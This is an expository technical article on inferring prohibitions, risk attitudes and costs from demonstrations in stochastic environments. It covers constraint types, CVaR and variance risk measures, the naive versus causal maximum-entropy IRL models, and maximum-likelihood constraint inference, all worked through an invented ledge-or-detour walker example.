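# Telling prohibition from risk aversion when learning from demonstrations in stochastic environments

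## Why a demonstrator may avoid a region: prohibition, danger or variable outcomes

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a program learns how to act from recorded behaviour. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify, such as driving a car or scrambling an egg. The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour was recorded.

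In a stochastic environment, the same action in the same state can lead to different results. This makes it hard to tell from recordings why a demonstrator never enters a region. The demonstrator may avoid the region because a rule forbids entering it, because something bad may happen there, or because outcomes there vary more than the demonstrator likes, and the recordings can be identical in all three cases.

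In an invented example, a walker can cross a slope by a ledge or a detour. The ledge takes 2 units of time or effort, but with probability 0.05 the walker slips into a ditch and needs 40 more. The detour always takes 6. Someone who watches the walker for a year sees them take the detour every day. The observer never sees a fall, so the 0.05 has to come from somewhere other than the recordings.

*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) describes a system that learns from videos of people, inferring risk from the regions they avoid and from small cues in how they move, including detours. It produces a map of risk across the scene that a robot's planner can use. Risk plausibly explains why people keep their hands away from a hot stove, but they more likely walk around a flower bed because they aren't supposed to step on it.

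### States, costs and two inference problems

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The walker's problem is easier to follow in costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped. The walker decides once, at the start of the slope, whether to take the ledge or the detour. The ledge leads to the ditch with probability 0.05 and to the far side with probability 0.95, while the detour always leads to the far side.

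A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Demonstrations are sequences of states and actions that some policy produced. The total cost $Z$ of a sequence is random because the states visited depend partly on chance.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from behaviour what a demonstrator is trying to achieve, in the form of a reward or cost function. Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), is the problem of inferring what a demonstrator may not do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that ICRL algorithms usually take the reward as known because many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward makes the constraints easier to find. *Learning Unknown Constraints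 without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still assumes a known reward in its main problem and leaves the unknown case to an appendix.

IRL has a convention of its own. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, point out that the literature typically treats people as risk-neutral, that is, as minimising expected cost and caring about nothing else in the distribution. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, still say this of most IRL models. For the walker the assumption gives a clear prediction. The expected cost of the ledge is

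$$0.95\times 2+0.05\times 42=4,$$

which is less than 6. A risk-neutral walker with these costs, and no rule to obey, takes the ledge every time. (Methods that allow for noisy choices, often by way of a quantity called causal entropy, would have the walker take it most of the time.) The actual walker never does, so something in the description is wrong, and there are several places to look for the mistake.

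### Rules that exclude the ledge

The bluntest possibility is a prohibition, also called a hard constraint: a rule that excludes a state or action whatever the gain from using it. Give every pair of state and action a number $c(s,a)$ that is positive when the rule forbids the pair. The prohibition then reads

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[c(s_t,a_t)\le 0\right]=1\quad\text{for every step } t.$$

If the ledge belongs to a neighbour who has fenced it off, the walker never compares 4 with 6. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes constraints as behaviours that are "expressly forbidden or infeasible", and argues that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is better expressed as a constraint than as a penalty in the reward. However, a behaviour that is infeasible for the demonstrator may be feasible for the robot. A walker with a bad knee leaves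 the same recording as a walker facing a fence, but only the fence is relevant to a robot with good legs.

A prohibition can also apply to either an action or an outcome. The walker can fully obey a ban on taking the ledge, because that is an action. A ban on falling into the ditch concerns an outcome and, read strictly, also rules out the ledge, where the chance of a fall is 0.05. If the detour carried even a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, this ban would leave the walker no permitted way across. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) argues that hard constraints are inadequate in stochastic domains because the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero. This objection is right about outcomes but weaker for actions, which a demonstrator usually does control. The difficulty hardly arises in the formulation that Zhang and colleagues use,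 because the current state and action determine the next state with certainty. Their probability of 1 is taken only over starting states and the demonstrator's own choices.

A chance constraint relaxes the ban on outcomes. It says that an action may lead to a bad state $\bar{s}$ with at most a stated probability $\psi$:

$$p(\bar{s}\mid s,a)\le\psi.$$

Liu and colleagues report that earlier work on constraint inference in stochastic environments used this form. A limit of 1% rules out the ledge, where the chance of a fall is 5%, but allows the detour. However, the limit applies to each action separately, so someone who takes twenty steps, each with a 1% chance of a fall, has about an 18% chance of falling at some point. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) therefore also lists a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability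 of reaching any unsafe state at any point in the run.

The third kind of rule is an expected-cost constraint, or soft constraint. It gives the demonstrator a budget $\epsilon$ for the average total of some safety cost $c$, separate from the cost of walking:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\epsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let $c$ be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The ledge then has an expected safety cost of 0.05, and a budget of 0.01 rules it out. Soft constraints tolerate individual disasters as long as the average stays within budget. Setting the budget to the lowest cost possible, normally zero, turns the soft constraint back into a hard one.

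For the walker, who can fall only once, the chance of a fall equals the expected number of falls. The two can differ in longer runs, which may include several unsafe visits. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state can never exceed the expected number of visits, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this relationship into a constraint for training robots. Suppose a run passes through $T+1$ states and the designer wants the probability of any unsafe visit to be at most $\delta$. Each unsafe state adds $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to a running total, and each safe state subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$. The final total is the number of unsafe visits minus $\delta$. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps both the expected number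 of unsafe visits and the probability of any such visit at or below $\delta$.

Satisfying a chance constraint does not guarantee satisfying the corresponding budget on the expected number of unsafe steps. A robot that enters an unsafe zone in one run out of a hundred, and stays there for ten steps, has a 1% chance of entering the zone but an expected count of 0.1 unsafe steps per run. It satisfies a 5% chance constraint but exceeds a budget of 0.05 steps. Reporting a budget inferred from demonstrations as a tolerated probability is therefore a mistake, though often a cautious one.

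Budgets and joint chance constraints apply to a whole policy, and a policy may be random. A walker with a 1% allowance could take the ledge on one crossing in five, since $0.2\times 0.05=0.01$, and reduce the average cost from 6 to 5.6. A walker who never takes the ledge misses that saving. So the recordings fit a 1% limit on each action better than a 1% limit on the policy, unless the walker picks one path and sticks to it, as the simple version of the example assumes.

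### Attitudes to risk that reject the ledge

Perhaps no rule forbids the ledge, and the walker avoids it because they dislike the uncertain outcome. The standard tool for describing this preference is a risk measure, a function $\rho(Z)$ that turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single number for ranking the options. Expected cost is the risk-neutral choice of $\rho$. Other choices put more weight on bad outcomes or on the spread of outcomes.

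One of the most common is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In the words of *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021), it is the expectation of the cost in the worst $\alpha\cdot 100\%$ of cases. Take $\alpha=0.1$. Falls make up only half of the worst tenth of ledge crossings, and the other half has to consist of ordinary crossings that cost 2. The average over the worst tenth is

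$$\frac{0.05\times 42+0.05\times 2}{0.1}=22.$$

The detour's penalty is always 6, even in its worst tenth of outcomes, so a walker who ranks paths by their worst tenth prefers the detour by a wide margin.

Filling up the tenth with ordinary crossings may look like a fudge, but skipping that step gives wrong answers. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined the measure as the average loss given that the loss reaches a certain quantile, and assumed for simplicity that the distribution has no jumps. The ledge has nothing but jumps. Its 90% quantile is 2. Averaging over outcomes of 2 or more takes in every crossing and gives 4, while averaging over outcomes strictly above 2 takes in only the falls and gives 42. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows the simple definition breaking down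 in just this way and repairs it by treating the leftover probability separately. A formula that covers both kinds of distribution appears in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015):

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{w}\left\{w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-w)^{+}\right]\right\},$$

where $(Z-w)^{+}$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $w$, or zero if it doesn't. For the ledge the minimum is at $w=2$, and the formula gives $2+(0.05\times 40)/0.1=22$ again. At $\alpha=1$ CVaR is the plain expected cost, 4. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case, 42.

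CVaR can also be read as an ordinary expectation under distorted probabilities, as *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes. An adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, provided the total still comes to 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can raise the chance of a slip from 0.05 to 0.5, which makes the expectation half of 42 plus half of 2, or 22. The cautious walker therefore ranks these two paths exactly as a risk-neutral walker who believed that the ledge gives way half the time. Majumdar and colleagues count this as an advantage of coherent risk measures, the wider family that includes CVaR, because one model can then cover both dislike of risk and doubt about the probabilities. That is convenient for prediction, but a good fit doesn't show which of these explains the behaviour.

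Variance aversion is different again. Here the walker ranks paths by average cost plus a penalty on the variance:

$$\rho(Z)=\mathbb{E}[Z]+\lambda\,\text{Var}(Z).$$

The variance of the ledge's cost is $0.95\times(2-4)^2+0.05\times(42-4)^2=3.8+72.2=76$. With $\lambda=0.1$ the ledge scores $4+7.6=11.6$, and the detour, which has no variance, scores 6.

The 3.8 in that sum comes from the crossings that went well. They cost less than average, and the formula counts the difference against the ledge. The amount is trivial here, but the same rule can reject a path that is never worse than the alternative. A path that costs 6 and offers a 5% chance of finding something worth 40 also scores 11.6, so a variance-averse walker would choose a plain 6 instead. This breaks monotonicity, one of the axioms Majumdar and colleagues list for coherent risk measures, by which an option that never costs more must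 not rank as riskier. Mannor (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, grants that such criteria lack some desirable properties and sometimes lead to counterintuitive policies, but defends their importance in finance. The problem gets worse when there are many steps. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, show that an optimal decision-maker under a variance penalty starts to minimise its expected future reward once it has collected a large reward. They call this behaviour undesirable and study alternatives, including one that penalises only outcomes on the bad side of the average. Variance aversion is therefore a doubtful theory of a sensible person, but it is still a good theory of a demonstrator that is a program trained on a variance penalty.

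Any attitude to risk affects a demonstrator's choices only when outcomes are uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli model this attitude with a utility function, which increases with total reward and which the demonstrator applies to that total before averaging over possible outcomes. They prove that the function makes no difference to the best policy when transitions are deterministic. A prohibition can rule out a region even when outcomes are certain, as a fence keeps a demonstrator off a ledge whether or not the footing is good.

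### A walker who fears the ditch more

The walker may also be risk-neutral and have no rule to follow, but think that a fall has a cost of 100 instead of 40, perhaps because of brittle bones or stories about the ditch. The expected cost of the ledge is then $2+0.05\times 100=7$, which is higher than the cost of the detour. A mistaken belief about the odds can also lead the walker to avoid the ledge. If the walker puts the cost of a fall at 40 but the chance of a slip at 15%, the expected cost of the ledge is $2+0.15\times 40=8$.

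Rawat and Rust treat this as a basic limit on what behaviour can reveal. Without further assumptions, choices do not determine both what people want and what they believe. Researchers get around this by making an assumption about one of the two. For example, economists who study professional tennis have recovered servers' beliefs about where to serve, because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants only to win the game. There is no comparable assumption to make about how much this walker minds the ditch.

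The standard methods settle the question by assumption. Constraint inference with a known cost fixes the cost of the fall at 40, so it cannot infer that the walker fears the ditch more than that, and it will find a constraint. Ordinary IRL assumes risk neutrality and no rules, so it will infer a high cost for the ditch. Both methods reproduce the detour, and neither result is evidence against the other. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) gives some idea of how a wrong assumption affects learning. In a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians, learners recovered better rewards when their model of risk matched the teacher's. This held for both expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and feel losses more than gains. The teachers were synthetic and supplied preferences, not demonstrations,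 so the experiment shows the mechanism but not how large the effect is with people.

None of the explanations needs finely tuned numbers, either. Each predicts the detour over a wide range of settings:

| Explanation | Ledge | Detour | Predicts the detour when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on the ledge | excluded | allowed | the ban is in force |
| Chance constraint, 1% per action | 5% chance of a fall | 0% | the limit is below 5% |
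| Expected-cost constraint, budget of 0.01 falls | 0.05 | 0 | the budget is below 0.05 |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | 22 | 6 | the worst fraction is below 50% |
| Mean plus 0.1 times variance | 11.6 | 6 | the weight on variance is above about 0.026 |
| Risk-neutral, fall costs 100 | 7 | 6 | the fall costs more than 80 |

A robot that will only ever cross this slope can copy the walker without knowing why the walker avoids part of it. The reason matters when the robot has to act somewhere else. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a route through some state earns a reward of 10, a route around it earns 9, and the demonstrator always goes around. Either a ban on the state or a penalty slightly larger than 1 would explain this choice. Where the way around earns a little less, a learner that inferred the penalty will go straight through, while one that inferred the ban will still keep out.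 The first learner breaks the ban if it was real, and the second may take a very long detour around harmless ground if it wasn't. A learner can also confuse the demonstrator's preferences with the workings of the environment. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car whose designers inferred its reward from city data, without separating the two, may drive well in the city and fail on rural roads, where traffic follows different probabilities.

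## How to score demonstrations when outcomes depend partly on chance

A learner usually measures how well each explanation of the walker's detours fits the recordings by its likelihood, the probability that the recorded behaviour would occur if the explanation were true. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood, measured in nats. A certain event has a surprise of 0 nats, and an event with a 1% chance has a surprise of about 4.6 nats. The surprises of separate crossings add up.

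Demonstrators make mistakes, so a learner that assumed perfect choices would give many real recordings a likelihood of zero. Most methods therefore assume that demonstrators are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. In a stochastic environment, a recording reflects both the demonstrator's choices and luck, and only the choices carry information about what the demonstrator wants.

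### Maximum entropy in deterministic environments

One influential model of noisy choices comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. They then look for a probability distribution over paths whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would express preferences that the data don't support. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, this gives a path $\zeta$ the probability

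$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{\mathcal{N}},$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the path's total reward and $\mathcal{N}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Many versions divide the reward by a temperature first. A low temperature describes a demonstrator who nearly always picks the best path, and a high one describes someone who picks almost at random. At a temperature of 1, which the calculations below use unless they give another, a walker facing a perfectly safe ledge would take the detour with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-2})=0.018$.

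The formula suits deterministic environments because choosing actions there means choosing a path. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road map with more than 300,000 segments. The map was deterministic, so a driver who turned left always ended up on the street to the left. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route matched the driver's route for 78.8% of the distance. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4%, and a model that treated each turn as a separate choice matched 77.3%.

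That last model differs from the path formula in how it counts alternatives. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third, while the turn-by-turn model gives half to the route that starts separately and a quarter to each of the others. Under the path formula, an option gains probability from having many good continuations, so the scores depend on how the modeller lists the options. For example, entering the walker's detour as two equally long footpaths would nearly double its probability.

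### A formula that allows for good luck

The obvious way to add chance is to multiply each path's score by the probabilities of the transitions along it:

$$P(\zeta)\propto e^{R(\zeta)}\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The 2008 paper uses this as an approximation and states the assumption behind it, which is that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The ledge is a bad fit for that assumption, because the chance of a fall is the only thing wrong with it. The safe crossing and the fall together have a weight of

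$$0.95\,e^{-2}+0.05\,e^{-42}\approx e^{-2.05}.$$

This naive model therefore scores the ledge as if its cost were fixed at about 2.05. It assigns the detour a probability of 0.019, hardly more than if the ledge were safe.

The penalty for falling should lower the predicted probability of choosing the ledge. The naive model instead applies it to the path that ends in a fall, so the path that crosses safely gets nearly all the probability. The model predicts that about two in $10^{19}$ ledge crossings end in the ditch, but the true rate is one in twenty.

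Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a starker example. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a longer but certain route, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The naive formula penalizes the shortcut's good outcome by $\log 2$, about 0.69, and gives the bad outcome almost no weight. If later rewards are discounted heavily enough, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the certain route always has the higher expected return.

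*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains the mistake in terms of control. Its approach, control as inference, plans by assuming that a path turned out well and inferring which actions probably led to it. This assumption should change the probabilities of the actions, but it also changes the probabilities of the transitions. The calculation then describes an agent that can influence whether the ledge holds, with a penalty for departing from the true odds. Such an agent would sensibly use its influence to remove rare disasters, and would then have little reason to avoid the ledge.

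The naive model also scores recordings of actual accidents badly. Suppose another walker takes the ledge and falls. The model gives that recording a surprise of about 43 nats, nearly all of it from the penalty for landing in the ditch, as if the walker had decided to fall. If a learner has many recordings of ledge crossings, one in twenty of which ends in the ditch, and estimates the penalty by maximising the naive likelihood, its estimate will be roughly zero, because the formula produces falls as often as they occur only when the penalty is that small. The algorithm in the 2008 paper avoids this last mistake because it uses the true transition probabilities to predict how often a demonstrator will visit each state, but it still takes its action probabilities from the optimistic sums.

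The 2008 paper also has an exact version of its model, but it usually takes too much computation to be practical. This version draws the result of every possible action in advance, which makes the environment deterministic, then applies the path formula and averages over the draws. For the ledge, this describes a walker who knows before setting out whether the footing will hold, whereas a real walker finds out only while crossing. The modeled walker takes the detour with probability 0.018 when the ledge is going to hold and almost always when it isn't, for an overall probability of 0.067.

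### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman recursion

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey correct the model by restricting what each choice may depend on. The ordinary conditional probability of an action sequence given a state sequence lets an early action depend on a later state. They replace it with a causally conditioned probability, in which each action depends only on what the demonstrator has already seen and done. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), develops the same principle for control problems and games.

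In a Markov decision process, the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. Causal entropy is then the expected total surprise of the demonstrator's choices:

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Randomness in the environment adds nothing to this sum. Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of a whole path equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. A model that maximised ordinary entropy would therefore favour actions with unpredictable results, and would give the ledge a bonus of about 0.20 nats for that reason alone.

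The method looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose expected features match the demonstrations:

$$\max_\pi H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\left[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The transition probabilities stay at their true values, so the policy is the only thing that can change.

The standard way to handle the matching condition is to give each feature a multiplier $\theta$ and add the weighted mismatch to the objective. The demonstrations' average is a constant, so for given multipliers the policy has to maximise

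$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\right],\qquad r(s,a)=\theta^{\top}f(s,a).$$

The multipliers have become reward weights. The model now describes a demonstrator who maximises expected reward plus a bonus for unpredictable choices.

The solution works backwards from the last step. Let $V(s')$ be the highest value of this objective that the demonstrator can still achieve from state $s'$, with $V=0$ once the task is over. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, before any bonus for that choice, is

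$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

In state $s$, the policy has to maximise $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$ with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a)$ plus a number that is the same for every action. Making the probabilities add up to 1 fixes that number:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

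Putting this policy back into the sum gives exactly $V(s)$, so the same calculation can move on to the previous step.

The equations for $Q$ and $V$ are the soft Bellman recursion. The ordinary Bellman recursion, a standard way to compute optimal policies, takes the maximum over actions where this one takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The naive model has the same equations for $V$ and for the choice probabilities. It differs only in how it values the next state:

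$$Q_{\text{naive}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}.$$

In this version one very good outcome can dominate the sum, even if the likely outcomes are terrible.

To fit the reward weights, a learner solves the soft Bellman recursion with its current weights and compares the resulting policy's expected features with those of the demonstrations. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. Gleave and Toyer show that, when rewards are linear in the features, these adjustments also increase the expected likelihood of the demonstrations. The log-likelihood has separate terms for choices and transitions, and the transition terms don't depend on the weights. So a walker who takes the ledge and falls gets the same score for that choice as one who takes it and gets across.

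Chance can still skew a small sample. Ten ledge crossings have about a 60% chance of including no fall. Any policy that uses the ledge has an expected number of falls above zero, so a learner that tries to match a sample with no falls will keep raising the penalty for falling and never reach a match. It can avoid this by calculating the expected number of falls from the recorded choices and the known 5% risk. The 2010 paper notes that its matching condition can be met when both averages use the same transition probabilities.

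Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, among predictors that receive each state only when it occurs, the causal model has the smallest worst-case surprise over all demonstrators with the given average features. The naive formula lacks this guarantee. But the guarantee is about how well the model predicts choices, and a model can predict choices well while being wrong about the reasons for them.

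The 2010 paper tests the causal model on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The training data were five deliberately imperfect attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long. A controller built from the learned costs performed at least as well as the demonstrations, while an earlier method that looked for costs under which the demonstrations were optimal performed poorly. The test shows that the causal model can learn from noisy behaviour when outcomes are partly random. It didn't include the naive formula, so it doesn't measure how much correcting that formula helps.

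### Scoring the walker's detour

For the walker, $V$ is 0 on the far side and −40 in the ditch. The soft Bellman recursion gives

$$Q(\text{ledge})=-2+0.95\times 0+0.05\times(-40)=-4,\qquad Q(\text{detour})=-6.$$

The ledge's score is now its expected cost. At the start, $V=\log(e^{-4}+e^{-6})=-3.87$, so the walker takes the detour with probability $e^{-6+3.87}=0.119$. The difference from the naive model grows quickly with the harm a fall does:

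| Extra cost of a fall | Ledge's cost, naive | Detour probability, naive | Ledge's cost, causal | Detour probability, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.018 |
| 40 | 2.05 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 0.019 | 7 | 0.731 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 0.019 | 52 | above 0.999 |

With the original cost of 40, one detour has a surprise of 3.97 nats under the naive model and 2.13 under the causal one. If a ban closed the ledge, the detour would be certain and its surprise would be zero, so the surprise under each model equals the evidence that one detour gives for a ban. The naive model's extra 1.84 nats come entirely from its mistake about luck. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against a ban, a ban becomes the more likely explanation after two detours with the naive model and after four with the causal one.

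If the penalty for a fall is 100 and the learner knows it, the detour is unsurprising under the causal model, at 0.31 nats. Under the naive model, the surprise is still 3.97 nats per detour, so a learner using that model will soon conclude that a rule forbids the ledge, when the walker is only comparing average penalties.

This matters for constraint inference because some methods choose the constraint that removes the most probability from paths that no demonstrator takes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this with the path formula for deterministic environments. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) switch to causal entropy when they extend the method to stochastic environments in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*. In their survey, Liu and colleagues also match causal entropy to stochastic environments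 and non-causal entropy to deterministic ones.

Methods that work without a model of the environment often still assume that it is deterministic. Gleave and Toyer discuss two well-known examples, guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, which researchers have applied to simulated robots with continuous movements. Guided cost learning builds on the path formula. Adversarial IRL can start from causal entropy, but many of its key results hold only in deterministic environments. Anyone who uses these methods to explain why a demonstrator avoids a risky region needs to check how much chance affects outcomes in the environment.

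### Optimism as an appetite for risk

The naive score is also a familiar risk measure. Exponential utility ranks uncertain costs by

$$\rho_\eta(Z)=\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\eta Z}\right].$$

A positive $\eta$ means risk aversion and a negative $\eta$ means risk seeking, though some papers reverse the sign. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the measure approaches expected cost. According to *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model* (2021), control theorists have studied this criterion since the 1970s. Setting $\eta=-1$ for the ledge gives $-\log(0.95e^{-2}+0.05e^{-42})=2.05$, exactly the naive score. So the naive model describes a possible walker, but a strongly risk-seeking one.

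Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, prove the connection for whole sequences of decisions. They start with the distribution over paths that control as inference produces by assuming success, then look for the policy whose actual paths come closest to it. They measure closeness with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, and choosing a member of the family is the same as choosing $\eta$. The best policy approaches the causal model's as $\eta$ goes to zero and the naive model's as $\eta$ goes to −1. In a deterministic environment every $\eta$ gives the same policy, so the taxi data, which used a deterministic road map, could not have exposed the problem.

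For small $\eta$, exponential utility is close to expected cost plus $\eta/2$ times the variance. At $\eta=-0.01$ this approximation gives 3.62 for the ledge, near the exact value of 3.66. At $\eta=-1$ it gives −34, which is impossible for a path that never costs less than 2. Mild risk seeking therefore works like a bonus for variance, but the naive model is far outside the range where the approximation holds and scores the ledge almost entirely by its best outcome.

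*Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about control as inference, which it calls inherently risk-seeking. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the connection to continuous-time systems, again for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents.

The naive model is harder to interpret because temperature controls both how consistent the walker is and how much risk it accepts. At a temperature of 10 the naive score for the ledge is 2.50, and at 100 it is 3.66, close to the expected cost. Lowering the temperature pushes the score towards 2. A modeller who lowers it to describe a more consistent walker will therefore also make the walker more reckless. Ito and Kashima's version has a separate setting for risk.

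### What the causal model still gets wrong

The causal model no longer treats the demonstrator as risk-seeking, but it still assumes they are risk-neutral. It would give the detour the same probability, 0.119, if the ledge were replaced by a path with a guaranteed cost of 4. If a walker takes the detour every day because a 5% chance of landing in the ditch is too high, the model will therefore rate that choice as unlikely every time.

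Raising the temperature helps only a little. At a temperature of 10, each detour has a surprise of 0.80 nats. As long as the ledge has the lower expected cost, the model can't assign the detour a probability above one half, so the surprise never falls below $\log 2$, or 0.69. Ten detours in a row are therefore at least 1,024 times as likely under a ban as under the causal model without one, whatever the temperature. A learner that considers only these two explanations will conclude that there is a ban, even if the walker is just cautious.

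McPherson and colleagues suggest future work consider whether risk-sensitive models fit human experts better. For the walker, exponential utility with $\eta=0.1$ raises the ledge's score to 15.0. The same choice rule then predicts that the walker takes the detour 99.99% of the time, even without a ban.

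## Inferring forbidden actions and tolerated levels of risk in small environments

A learner that knows how the walker values each path can predict how often the walker would take the ledge if no rule applied. If the recordings show far fewer ledge crossings than predicted, a rule may be keeping the walker away. Constraint inference formalizes this reasoning. Its simplest versions work in environments with few states and actions, where a program can test a ban on each one in turn.

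Scobee and Sastry, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the standard method for deterministic environments. They built on Chou and colleagues' idea that a region may be forbidden if a demonstrator could have earned a higher reward by going through it but never did. Many regions usually fit that description, and the earlier method had no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry rank them by how much banning each one would increase the likelihood of the demonstrations.

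### Removing the paths that nobody takes

The learner starts with a nominal model of the environment and the reward that leaves out the unknown rules. In one of Scobee and Sastry's examples, a nominal model of driving allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². In recordings, a particular car might never exceed 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of a weak engine. The method searches for both kinds of limit without distinguishing between them.

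A candidate constraint can exclude a state, an action, or a feature such as a type of surface. The learner deletes the excluded choices from the nominal model. It also deletes any action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions, and repeats this until there is nothing more to delete. The path formula for deterministic environments then applies only to the paths that remain:

$$P_C(\zeta)=\frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if }\zeta\text{ obeys }C,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\zeta\text{ obeys }C}e^{R(\zeta)}.$$

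If any demonstration breaks a candidate constraint, the likelihood of the whole set is zero and the learner drops the candidate. If all $N$ demonstrations obey it, their likelihood is the product of their $e^{R(\zeta)}$ terms divided by $Z(C)^N$. The reward is known, so the product is the same for every candidate, and the best candidate has the smallest $Z(C)$.

Let $m$ be the probability that a demonstrator with no extra rule would take a path that $C$ forbids. Adding $C$ multiplies the sum by $1-m$, so each demonstration becomes $1/(1-m)$ times as likely. The learner therefore searches for the ban that removes the most probability from paths that nobody took. If the ledge were perfectly safe, a walker with no ban would take it on 98.2% of crossings under the model, so adding a ban would make each detour about 56 times as likely.

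If a constraint could be any size, the best one would forbid everything that the recordings don't contain. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one state, action or feature at a time. In each round, the learner picks whichever candidate removes the most remaining probability, then updates its predictions. This greedy procedure may miss the best combination, which takes a lot of computation to find, but after $i$ rounds it has removed at least $1-((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best combination of $i$ constraints would remove. This bound is 75% for two constraints and about 70% for three, and it never drops below 63%.

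The learner also needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of paths is from the recorded one, and stop when the next constraint would reduce it by no more than a chosen threshold. For a constraint that every demonstration obeys, the reduction is $-\log(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of the remaining probability that the constraint removes. With their preferred threshold of 0.1, the learner therefore accepts any such constraint that removes more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability. The reduction doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so a constraint with a large $m$ is accepted as easily after one demonstration as after a hundred.

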